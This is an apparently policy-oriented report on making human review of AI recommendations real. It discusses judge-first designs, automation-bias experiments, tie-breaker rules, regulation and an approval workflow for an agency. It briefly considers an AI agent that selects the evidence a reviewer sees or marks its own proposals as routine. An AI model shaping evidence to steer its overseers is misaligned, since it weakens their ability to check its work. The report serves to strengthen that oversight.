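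The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them.

On the questions the AI got wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three forcing designs and 49% for people without any AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. Over all the questions, forcing made almost no difference (57% against 56%), which implies that it lowered accuracy by about five points on the questions the AI got right.

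The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a 30-second wait. Judging first does have the advantage of leaving a record.

### Two experiments with different results

Two experiments from 2026 tested judging first with people training for or working in a profession. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), trainee teachers at a Chinese university responded to 12 classroom scenarios. One described a student who rarely spoke in front of the class but took notes and finished the work. For each scenario, participants chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons, and their answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's. Half of the AI's recommendations also matched the panel's choices. The other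 half contained a plausible error, such as mistaking the student's silence for a lack of engagement.

Yan randomly assigned 240 people to judge before seeing the AI's recommendation, see the recommendation first, or work without AI. Yan excluded those who rushed or failed an attention check and analysed the remaining 218.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI became less reliable with each block of ten sounds. Half the participants saw its answer before listening, while the other half classified each sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

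| | Yan | Schlicker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How often the AI was right | 50% throughout | 90%, then 60%, 50% and 0% |
| What participants knew about the AI | It had written the advice | It had been 96% accurate in testing |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong, judging first | 53.5% | 52.1% (last block) |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong, seeing the AI first | 37.3% | 64.6% (last block) |

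Judging first clearly helped the trainee teachers when the AI's advice was misleading. Their odds of a right answer were 1.91 times those of trainees who saw the advice first (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59), and they copied the wrong recommendation in full 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8%. They did about as well as the group without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse.

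When the advice was good, the group that judged first was right 65.2% of the time and the other group 66.2%. This difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy from judging first.

Yan didn't preregister the analysis, and the same experts approved both the right answers and the advice. Besides the difference in order, only participants who saw the AI's advice first were prompted to reread the scenario before their final answer. That prompt should, if anything, have reduced the advantage of judging first.

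In the heart-sound experiment, the two groups did about equally well overall (p = 0.72). The reversal in the last block is less certain than this lack of benefit. The gap between the groups changed significantly from block to block (p = 0.037), but a simple test on the last block alone, using the reported averages and spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.09. In that block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so they can't tell how much the mismatch contributed to the reversal.

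### Why participants gave up better answers

The judge-first group's first verdicts help explain the heart-sound result. The group's unaided accuracy didn't change significantly over the four blocks (p = 0.44), so the participants hadn't become worse at the task. But from the second block on, people who had seen the AI's answer did worse on average than the judge-first group had without it.

In the last block there were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so every participant who switched to match it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. An organisation that used the participants' first answers instead of their final ones would have made better decisions.

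Participants had little reason to suspect this, because the researchers had told them the AI was 96% accurate and it then got nine of the first ten sounds right. As it deteriorated, participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their first verdicts had fallen significantly by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

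The 96% figure was itself a disclosure of the kind that should help an approver decide how much to check. In this experiment, it may have made people slower to notice a failure, because it described how the AI had performed in testing rather than how it was performing that day. That explanation is plausible but untested, because every group was given the figure.

The trainee teachers had no such figure, and their AI was wrong half the time from the start. They could also reread the scenario and check both answers against it. Someone who hears a faint murmur can replay the recording but has only an impression to compare with the AI's answer. The teachers also had to give a reason, whereas the other participants recorded only "normal" or "abnormal" and their confidence. Neither experiment varied these features separately. Still, judging first would probably help the manager more with a dispute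 over placement records than with one over whether an interviewee sounded sincere.

### Experts who overturned their own estimates

Experienced specialists also give up right answers after seeing an AI's wrong ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that a common DNA test requires. In 38 cases, the expert was right alone but wrong with the AI, whose own estimate was also wrong.

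The paper reports this as an automation-bias rate of 7%, or 38 of all 560 AI-assisted estimates. In many of those 560, bad advice could not have overturned a correct estimate, because the expert's first estimate was already wrong or the AI was right. The share of correct first estimates that bad advice overturned must therefore have been higher than 7%.

The AI also led experts to correct 29 wrong estimates, so it did slightly more harm than good on this measure. But the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. An estimate can move much closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line, so an agency could reach opposite conclusions about the same AI depending on the measure it chose.

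This study did not test judge-first review, because the experts made their first estimates two weeks earlier and no comparison group saw the AI first. Some of the 38 reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency, since people who estimate the same image twice often give different figures. But without the first estimates, the researchers couldn't have distinguished these apparent harms from mistakes the experts would have made anyway.

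Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. The countdown didn't change the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 either way, but it raised the average error in those cases from 19.4 points to 27.8.

### A first verdict needs evidence behind it

Recording an opinion does little good if it is based on little information. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, an AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when they had rated a product only from its description, but by only 0.39 points when they had also read the customer reviews and rated the product again.

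The people who read the reviews first had both seen more evidence and given an extra rating, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The evidence seems more important, because a rating based on a seller's description gives a person little basis for judging a summary of what buyers said.

The effect came mostly from negative summaries. In the researchers' model, a negative summary shown before the reviews moved attitudes by about 1.48 points, compared with 0.30 for a positive one. If the same holds for approvals, the order of the documents would matter most when the agent recommends closing a programme.

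This is another reason for the manager to start from original records, or a random sample of them. If the manager reads the agent's summary before recording a verdict, that verdict will mostly reflect the agent's view and provide little independent check on its recommendation.

### What judging first costs

People who have committed to an answer may refuse to change it even when they should. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. The AI was right about 94% of the findings. Eleven radiologists saw its answers from the start, and eight gave their own answers first. After seeing the AI's, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the ones on which they had disagreed with it.

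This stubbornness helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the judge-first group was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, the judge-first group was right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. Because the AI was usually right, the small loss offset the larger gain, and overall accuracy was 90% with judging first and 91% without. The study was too small to establish differences of this size. Judge-first radiologists who disagreed with the AI were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, which is worrying because disagreement is a good reason to ask for one.

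Yan's results allow a rough estimate of when the trade is worthwhile. Judging first gained 16.2 points on misleading advice and lost 1.0 point on good advice. If the AI gives good advice in a share p of cases, the gains and losses balance when

16.2 × (1 − p) = 1.0 × p, so p = 0.94.

Adjusted for participants' performance before the experiment, the loss on good advice is closer to 4.5 points, which lowers the threshold to about 78%. If an agency's AI is right more often than that, making managers judge first might reduce accuracy, unless the AI's mistakes do much more harm than the managers' own.

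*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no overall benefit from judging first when the AI was strong. The study tested 70 US doctors on written diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4, a model that is now old but scored about 90% on these cases without a doctor. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would determine a patient's treatment.

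Judging first took these doctors 57 seconds longer per case, though this difference could also be due to chance. Excluding six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions raised it to 92 seconds, about 15%. The radiologists took about 190 seconds per X-ray with either procedure. These figures probably understate the extra time an agency would need, because the participants had short cases and would have examined them anyway. A manager who now reads a two-page summary and signs would have to start reading the file.

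People may also resent the extra work. Buçinca and her co-authors found that participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and that people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. An agency that chose its procedure by asking managers which they preferred could easily choose the one that protects their judgment least.

Managers can also defeat the procedure by entering the first verdict carelessly. A manager who knows that the agent's answer is one click away might enter "continue, looks fine" every time. That offers no protection and also spoils the record, because the manager will later appear to have changed their mind when they never had a view. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose a similar procedure for accountants in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, though they have not tested it on any accountants. They warn that mandatory checks can become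 ceremonial.

Requiring a reason that cites a particular document would make this harder, though an AI could write the reason too. If the form allowed "undecided" as an answer, managers wouldn't have to invent a verdict. The first form should also have no option already ticked.

### What to do with the first verdict

The agency should hide the manager's first verdict from the AI agent until the agent has given its own answer. Otherwise the agent may repeat that verdict, and the manager could mistake the repetition for confirmation. In the experiment by Everett and colleagues, the doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. Even so, in a sample of cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's own 48% of the time, compared with 3%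 when the AI hadn't seen a doctor's answers.

When the two answers differ, the manager should have to name the evidence that settled the matter, whether they keep the first verdict or change it. If only a change required an explanation, keeping a wrong verdict would be easier than correcting it. The evidence should be something the manager can check, such as the agent's finding that half the placements ended within a month, and not just the fact that the agent disagreed. If the manager can't name any, a colleague who has seen neither answer could review the file. This is a sensible use of the record, but none of these experiments tested it.

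Recorded confidence can help decide which disagreements deserve that attention, but only if it reflects accuracy. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. Among Yan's trainee teachers facing misleading advice, confidence averaged 77% for right final answers and about 64% for wrong ones, so it was of some use in telling them apart. In the heart-sound experiment, confidence fell while unaided accuracy held steady. Before relying on managers' confidence, an agency should compare it with their past results.

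When the correct answer later becomes known, the agency can sort past disagreements into the four outcomes that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* describes for two-option decisions.

| First verdict | Agent's answer | Final verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct reliance on the AI |
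| Wrong | Right | Kept | Incorrect self-reliance |

If over-reliance on the AI is more common than correct reliance, the managers' first verdicts are better than their final ones. This was true in the last block of heart sounds. But revising raised the average score of the doctors who worked with GPT-4 from 75% to 82%. Their final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and worsened in 12. Whether the first or final verdict deserves more weight therefore depends on the AI, so an agency should repeat the comparison whenever it updates the agent.

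First verdicts can also reveal a failing AI before anyone knows the right answers. Suppose, for illustration, that managers working alone are right 75% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If the agent is right in a share q of cases, managers and agent will disagree in a share

0.75 × (1 − q) + 0.25 × q.

With the reliabilities from the heart-sound experiment, disagreement with the agent would rise from 30% in the first block to 45%, 50% and finally 75%. An agency that pooled the first verdicts of many managers could notice this trend even if hardly any of them did. Harder cases or less careful managers could also cause such a rise, but the agency would know to investigate. Final verdicts would hide part of the trend, because some managers would already have shifted towards the agent's answer.

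For decisions with no right answer, the change from first to final verdicts gives an estimate of the agent's influence. If managers choose closure in 40% of their first verdicts and 60% of their final ones, at least one decision in five changed. The agent's answer may have caused the change, or a second look at the file may have. The agency can separate these effects by asking managers to reconsider a random selection of cases without showing them the agent's answer.

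If the first verdicts prove consistently better than the final ones, the agency could also stop letting approvers revise their verdicts and instead use a fixed rule to combine each first verdict with the agent's answer.

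## Keeping human and AI judgments separate and combining them by rule

People's first verdicts are sometimes better than their revised ones, as in the last block of the heart-sound experiment. A fixed rule can combine the manager's verdict with the AI's answer without showing the manager that answer, so the manager can't defer to it or dismiss it.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule of this kind. For the job-training programme, it would have three steps:

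1. A manager and the AI each review the case and record a verdict (continue or discontinue) without access to the other's.
2. If the verdicts match, the decision is final.
3. If they differ, a second manager, who has seen neither verdict, breaks the tie.

### Ten sets of recorded decisions

Berger and colleagues tested this procedure by reanalysing ten sets of yes-or-no decisions from earlier studies, not by running it with live approvers. In those studies, people had judged cases both with and without AI advice. The data covered 41,809 choices by 1,229 people, including dermatologists checking skin lesions and members of the public trying to spot deepfakes. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of unaided people and counted how often the rule would have been right.

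The rule was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The difference could be due to chance in four of the sets, but the pooled advantage of about 4.5 points probably isn't. The advantage came from the roughly one-third of cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Who was right at first | Right in the end, with AI advice | Right in the end, with a tie-breaker |
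|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 34% | 71% |
| Only the person | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend. They therefore sided with the AI far more often when it was right, but also when it was wrong. Over all cases, the rule gained 10.4 points when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, these balance when

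10.4 × p = 11.9 × (1 − p), so p = 0.53.

The AI was right 77% of the time in these data, well above that. Judging first, by contrast, helps most when the AI is wrong. An agency therefore has more reason to consider the tie-breaker procedure if its AI is fairly reliable, and more reason to make managers judge first if the AI is unreliable.

Four of the studies also tested AI advice with some kind of explanation, in 16 versions and 50,390 further choices. The rule did better than 11 versions, about as well as two and worse than three. This slightly overstates the rule's advantage, because in three of the 11 versions it beat, people saw the AI's explanation but not its answer.

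All three defeats came from a study in which people tried to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Unaided, they were right 51.1% of the time, little better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. When the first person disagrees with a correct AI answer, a tie-breaker with that accuracy rejects the answer about half the time.

In the same study, telling people how accurate the AI was seems to have improved their decisions by about 13 points. The rule beat people who saw only the AI's answer by 6.6 points, but people who were also told its accuracy beat the rule by 6.0. This disclosure probably helped so much because the AI was far better than people were and people had been ignoring it.

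### A worked comparison

For yes-or-no cases, if everyone's mistakes are independent,

accuracy = ah + [a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h]t,

where a, h and t are the accuracies of the AI, the first person and the tie-breaker. The first term covers cases that the AI and the first person both get right. The square brackets contain the share of cases in which they disagree, and the tie-breaker gets a share t of those right. With a = 0.85 and h = t = 0.75,

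0.6375 + (0.2125 + 0.1125) × 0.75 = 0.881.

The agency needs a second manager in 32.5% of cases.

Now suppose that a single manager forms a view, sees the AI's answer and switches to it in 60% of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. The 60% is an assumption for illustration. Accuracy is then

0.6375 + 0.2125 × 0.6 + 0.1125 × 0.4 = 0.81.

| Arrangement | Right decisions | Managers per case |
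|---|---|---|
| One manager alone | 75% | 1 |
| One manager who switches in 60% of disagreements | 81% | 1 |
| Majority of managers (a third votes only if two disagree) | 84.4% | 2.4 |
| AI alone | 85% | 0 |
| Tie-breaker procedure | 88.1% | 1.3 |

Switching more often would help the single manager, but only up to the AI's own 85%. To beat that, the manager has to switch more readily when the AI is right than when it is wrong, which people do poorly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that found the same general pattern. People working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

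Some of the rule's advantage comes from the extra manager. With only two verdicts, a rule has to pick one of them whenever they differ. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a proof that fixed rules based only on overall accuracy generally can't beat both the person and the AI. The manager who breaks the tie adds new information about the case. Berger and colleagues compared their rule with single advised people, so they can't show what an agency would gain by spending the same staff time on a second advised person.

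The rule's accuracy depends heavily on who breaks ties. In the example, using a senior manager who is right 90% of the time raises accuracy to 93%, and that manager sees only a third of the cases. In the recorded data, a tie-breaker from the least accurate third made the rule slightly worse than ordinary advice.

Including the managers' judgments can also lower accuracy when the AI is very accurate. If the managers are right 75% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, the formula gives exactly 90%, the same as the AI alone. If the AI is more accurate than that, the procedure is less accurate than the AI alone.

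### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

The formula is too optimistic if the cases that mislead the AI also mislead people. Suppose the AI gets 15 of every 100 cases wrong, managers get those same 15 wrong, and everyone's individual accuracy stays the same. The procedure is then right 83.8% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. It also calls in a second manager in only 10% of cases. The 15 shared mistakes all count as agreement, so nobody looks at them again, and an agency might mistake the high rate of agreement for a good sign.

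Real data fall between these extremes. In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six datasets. In all six, the rule was more accurate than a three-person vote, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even where the AI was only slightly better than people. In five of the six, people's answers were more like one another's than like the AI's, which helps explain why replacing one human voter with an AI improved accuracy.

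That difference could shrink if managers consult an AI before recording their verdicts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI as a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. Two managers who ask the same chatbot about the file are no longer separate judges, even though neither has seen the official AI verdict.

For the same reason, a second AI is a poor substitute for the human tie-breaker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

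### Using the AI's confidence

A different rule accepts the AI's answer when the AI is confident and asks people otherwise. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this rule at Google DeepMind on 1,918 AI-written sentences that needed fact-checking. The AI was correct on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of human raters was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human vote was correct more often (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the human verdicts for those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the confidence cutoff that worked best on this same set of sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

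People don't always do better than an AI on the cases where it has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), unaided people were right on 28.4% of the items where the AI had low confidence, and the AI was right on 37.7%. An agency would have to check whether people do better on its own low-confidence cases before adopting a rule that sends those cases to people. It would also have to accept that most cases would get no human judgment, as was true of 85% of the sentences in the fact-checking experiment, so the rule could not serve as a form of human approval.

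### A tie-breaker who knows the AI's answer

The tie-breakers in Berger and colleagues' data were ordinary participants who had judged the case alone and didn't know their answers would settle disagreements. In live use, a second manager might know that the first manager and the AI disagreed. In a yes-or-no case, a second manager who knows this and sees the first manager's verdict can work out the AI's. The agency therefore has to hide both verdicts. It could also send the second manager some cases on which the first manager and the AI agreed, so that being asked doesn't reveal a disagreement.

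Healio (2022) reports a randomised trial in which 149 pathologists diagnosed skin biopsies without help and, more than a year later, saw the same images with another pathologist's diagnosis attached. Their second diagnoses moved towards the one they had been shown. According to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), this happened even to pathologists who said that such diagnoses did not influence them, and it led pathologists to change correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. Most of them still preferred to see the earlier diagnosis. That diagnosis came from a person, so an AI's might have a weaker or stronger effect.

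Seeing the AI's answer can also lead people to reject it too often. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied past mammograms from 45,602 British women. A radiologist or other trained reader and an AI each read the mammograms, and pairs of human readers who could see the AI's marks then settled disagreements. At one of the two centres, the pairs also reviewed cases that both the first reader and the AI had flagged. The arrangement was about as accurate as using two human readers and cut estimated reading time by 40%, although 53% more cases went to a pair.

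But the AI had also flagged many cancers that doctors didn't find until later, and most of that benefit was lost when the pairs reviewed the cases. Before the review, the reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers found between screenings, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. Afterwards the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The pairs rejected 93 of the AI's correct warnings and 2,307 of its 3,124 false ones. Blind pairs might not have done better, because many of these cancers were very hard to see and the AI had often marked the wrong place.

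If the agency can't hide the first verdict, it should probably say whether a person or an AI gave it. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed four radiologists the marks of a first reader, either a colleague or an AI. They told the radiologists which it was in a random half of cases. The radiologists corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't (p = 0.029). This is one of the few results where a source label helped, perhaps because radiologists know what kinds of mistakes to expect from an AI.

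Hiding the AI's answer is practical, at least in a hospital. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a working screening service in which neither the first two readers nor the third reader who settled their disagreements could see the AI's result. Senior readers saw it only in a later check of cases that the AI had flagged for recall but the earlier readers had not.

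### Proposals that the AI wrote

The tie-breaker procedure works only when verdicts can match. If one manager wants to move the evening classes and the AI wants to shorten the course, it isn't clear whether they disagree, and a second manager might prefer a third plan. Berger and colleagues think the rule might also work for open-ended problems but have not tested it on any.

An agency could turn a proposal into a yes-or-no question by asking whether to approve the AI's plan. But an AI that has just proposed a plan will nearly always vote for it. If the first manager approves the plan, it takes effect. If the first manager rejects it, a second manager gets a chance to approve it. Suppose that each manager independently rejects 75% of bad plans. A single approver would let through 25% of them, while the tie-breaker procedure would let through

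1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 44%.

The procedure would therefore weaken the safeguard it was supposed to improve. The agency could instead require two managers to separately approve each AI-written plan, which would let through about 6% of bad plans but also block more good ones.

### Decisions with no right answer

When reasonable people can disagree about whether to keep the programme, there is no accuracy for the formula to calculate. The rule still gives the AI's lean a vote. Suppose that a share p of managers would choose closure on their own. If the AI favours closure, the programme closes unless two managers in a row vote to keep it, which makes the chance of closure 1 − (1 − p)². If the AI favours keeping it, both managers must vote to close it, and the chance is p². The decision's dependence on the AI's lean is the difference:

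1 − (1 − p)² − p² = 2p(1 − p).

When managers are evenly split, this difference is 50 percentage points, even though no manager has seen the AI's answer. When 90% of them favour closure, it is 18 points. Keeping verdicts separate thus protects each manager's judgment, but the AI's answer can still affect the agency's decision, especially on the most contested questions. A vote among three managers would not depend on the AI's answer, provided that the AI hadn't also shaped the file they read.

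The agency could instead split the question. It could use the tie-breaker procedure to settle whether at least half of the trainees still had jobs after a year, which is a matter of fact. The managers could then judge among themselves whether that result is worth the programme's cost.

### Who answers for the decision

Berger and colleagues argue that their rule preserves accountability because at least one person approves every final decision. In yes-or-no cases, this is true in the sense that the outcome always matches at least one person's verdict. But whenever the tie-breaker sides with the AI, the two people disagree and the AI's vote decides the outcome. This happens in about 19% of cases in the worked example. Neither manager has consented to the combined decision, because each has only given an opinion on the file.

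The agency should therefore be accountable for the decision, through a named official who adopted the rule, chose the AI and can suspend both. The managers should be accountable for how carefully they reached their own verdicts, but not for an outcome they voted against. If the trainees appeal, the official has to give them reasons for closing the programme and can't just cite the two-out-of-three vote.

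That official also needs the power to stop a decision in exceptional cases. Campagner and colleagues discuss what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases, named after the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema when he has just broken his leg. The official might know that the programme's largest employer closed yesterday. But an official who can overturn any result after seeing the AI's judgment is again reviewing an AI recommendation. The agency can limit this by allowing an override only for a specific fact that was missing from the file, and by sending the case back to new judges with that fact included.

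## Setting up an approval process and testing whether the review is real

An official who is responsible for a decision should be able to show that somebody really examined it. Some laws mainly require reviewers to know that they might defer to a machine, while new rules in Colorado push employers to keep evidence of the review.

### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. Providers must design each system so that overseers can understand the system's limits, override it and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to measure whether the overseers catch mistakes.

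Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An organisation should check which date applies to its system.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court also relied mainly on awareness in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, but only if the score came with written cautions. These explain that the maker keeps its method secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. This requirement goes beyond awareness, but a judge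 influenced by the score could still write a sound explanation, as many analysts in the Anthropic trial did.

Colorado's rules come closest to demanding proof of review. They implement a state law, effective 1 January 2027, on automated decisions about individuals in areas such as hiring and housing. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the version that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November. If an employer reviews an AI's score or recommendation about a candidate before or during the decision, the state presumes that the AI's output materially influenced the outcome. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A hiring manager who also interviewed the candidates and read their work samples could probably provide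 that evidence, but one who just hired the top name on a ranked list could not.

The presumption determines whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated. An employer that can't rebut it may keep using the tool, but must explain the tool's role to rejected candidates within 30 days. Candidates can also request a human review, in which AI "may not assist". Staney reports that, as of 3 December, the rules were not yet final and a court had suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

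An employer could meet Colorado's conditions without having an independent reviewer. The analysts in the Anthropic trial had the time, expertise and freedom to disagree, but they usually agreed with the view the agent leaned toward.

Business groups have the opposite worry. An October draft applied the presumption when the decision was consistent with the AI's output. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this would penalise trained reviewers who reached the same conclusion independently. Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But if reviewers saw the AI's score before deciding, an outsider can't tell those who agreed with it from those who deferred to it.

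Having reviewers record a verdict before they see the score would help. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) listed such a verdict as possible evidence in one of two versions under consideration in August. According to Crenshaw, the department chose the other version, which doesn't mention it. An employer could still offer such a verdict as evidence of independent review.

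The adopted rules count a decision that went against the AI's output as evidence for the employer. This is a poor measure, because people often reject good advice, and an employer might be tempted to overrule the AI occasionally just to create such evidence. The law also exempts tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review, even though a summary can influence a decision by what it leaves out.

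California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January, apply only to technology that a business uses to make significant decisions without human involvement, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

These laws probably wouldn't apply to the decision about the job-training programme, because it concerns a service and not an individual, but they do suggest what the agency should be able to show. In an example from the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a school tells a student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". An agency that tells its trainees something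 similar needs evidence that the reviewer did verify the outcome.

### Choosing a safeguard

Few agencies have time to review every proposal in full. Suppose the manager receives 40 proposals a week and a review that starts from original records takes 90 minutes. Reviewing all of them this way would take 60 hours. If only five are serious enough to need that review and the other 35 take five minutes each, the total is about ten and a half hours.

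A proposal is serious if it would be hard to reverse or could make someone lose a job, money or a service they depend on. A person should decide which proposals are serious, either case by case or by writing a fixed rule. If the agent could mark its own proposals as routine, it would be deciding how closely people check its work.

| Type of decision | Safeguard | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes and easy to reverse | Show the recommendation and audit a sample | A full review would cost more than most mistakes |
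| High stakes, with a right answer, and the AI is reliable | Combine separate verdicts by rule, or show the AI's answer with its accuracy on similar cases | People often reject good advice |
| High stakes, with a right answer, and the AI is unreliable or untested | Judge first | The manager's own verdict may be better than the AI's |
| High stakes, with no right answer | Judge first, or never show the recommendation | The AI's lean could decide the outcome |

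If the AI also selected the evidence, the manager needs material that the AI didn't choose or summarise, whichever safeguard the agency uses. The tie-breaker procedure is unsuitable for approving plans that the AI wrote.

Closing the job-training programme would be hard to reverse, reasonable people could disagree about it, and the agent chose which nine of the 400 documents to mention. The agency should therefore use judge-first review and have the manager start from the original records.

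### One approval from start to finish

Before the agent runs, a review officer who had no part in choosing it writes down the question and how the agency will measure success, such as the share of trainees still in work after twelve months. Choices like these largely predicted the final recommendations in the Anthropic trial, so the agency shouldn't leave them to the agent.

| Step | What the manager sees | What the system records |
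|---|---|---|
| 1. Original records | The placement data, 20 random documents from the file, and any allegation of fraud or danger | Which documents the manager opened, and for how long |
| 2. First verdict | A form offering "continue", "discontinue" and "undecided", with nothing ticked | The verdict, its main reason, a supporting document and the manager's confidence |
| 3. Notice | The agent's version, its vendor's interest in the outcome, and how often it recommends closure on evenly balanced files | The exact wording |
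| 4. The agent's case | Its summary and recommendation, the results under other defensible measures, and documents that point the other way | The agent's instructions, the documents it read and everything on the screen |
| 5. Final verdict | The first verdict beside the agent's recommendation | The final verdict and the evidence that settled it |

The review officer adds the serious allegations in step 1 because a random sample of 20 would probably miss a single letter about fraud. People should find these allegations, perhaps with a keyword search, so that the selection doesn't depend on the agent.

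The manager knows from the start that an AI agent will also review the file, but gets the detailed notice only after recording a first verdict. If the notice came earlier, a manager who read that the vendor sells a replacement for the programme could guess the agent's recommendation, and that guess could anchor the verdict. The manager reads the notice before seeing the agent's figures, so they can allow for possible bias before giving the figures any weight. The review officer gives the notice because people seem to find bad advice easier to reject when someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict of interest.

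The manager should also be able to refuse without accusing anyone. The form has a "send back" button next to "approve", with neutral reasons such as "the placement data are inconclusive". Only the review officer and auditors can see individual refusals. The vendor and the colleague who chose the agent see only quarterly totals for all managers combined. The privacy is incomplete because they will notice that the programme is still open, but they needn't learn who refused or why.

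If a refusal means more analysis, the review officer gives that work to someone other than the manager, so that the manager doesn't approve a weak proposal to avoid extra work. The programme stays open until someone approves its closure. Because this default favours the programme, the review officer also sets a date for a new decision.

Finally, the manager signs a statement about what they did: "I read these records, recorded a verdict before seeing the agent's recommendation, and then made this decision." The statement doesn't cover whether the AI influenced them, because they can't know.

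### Deciding what success means

A process can follow all these steps and still produce careless reviews, so the agency has to test it. The agency should first decide what result counts as success. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards: people working with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone.

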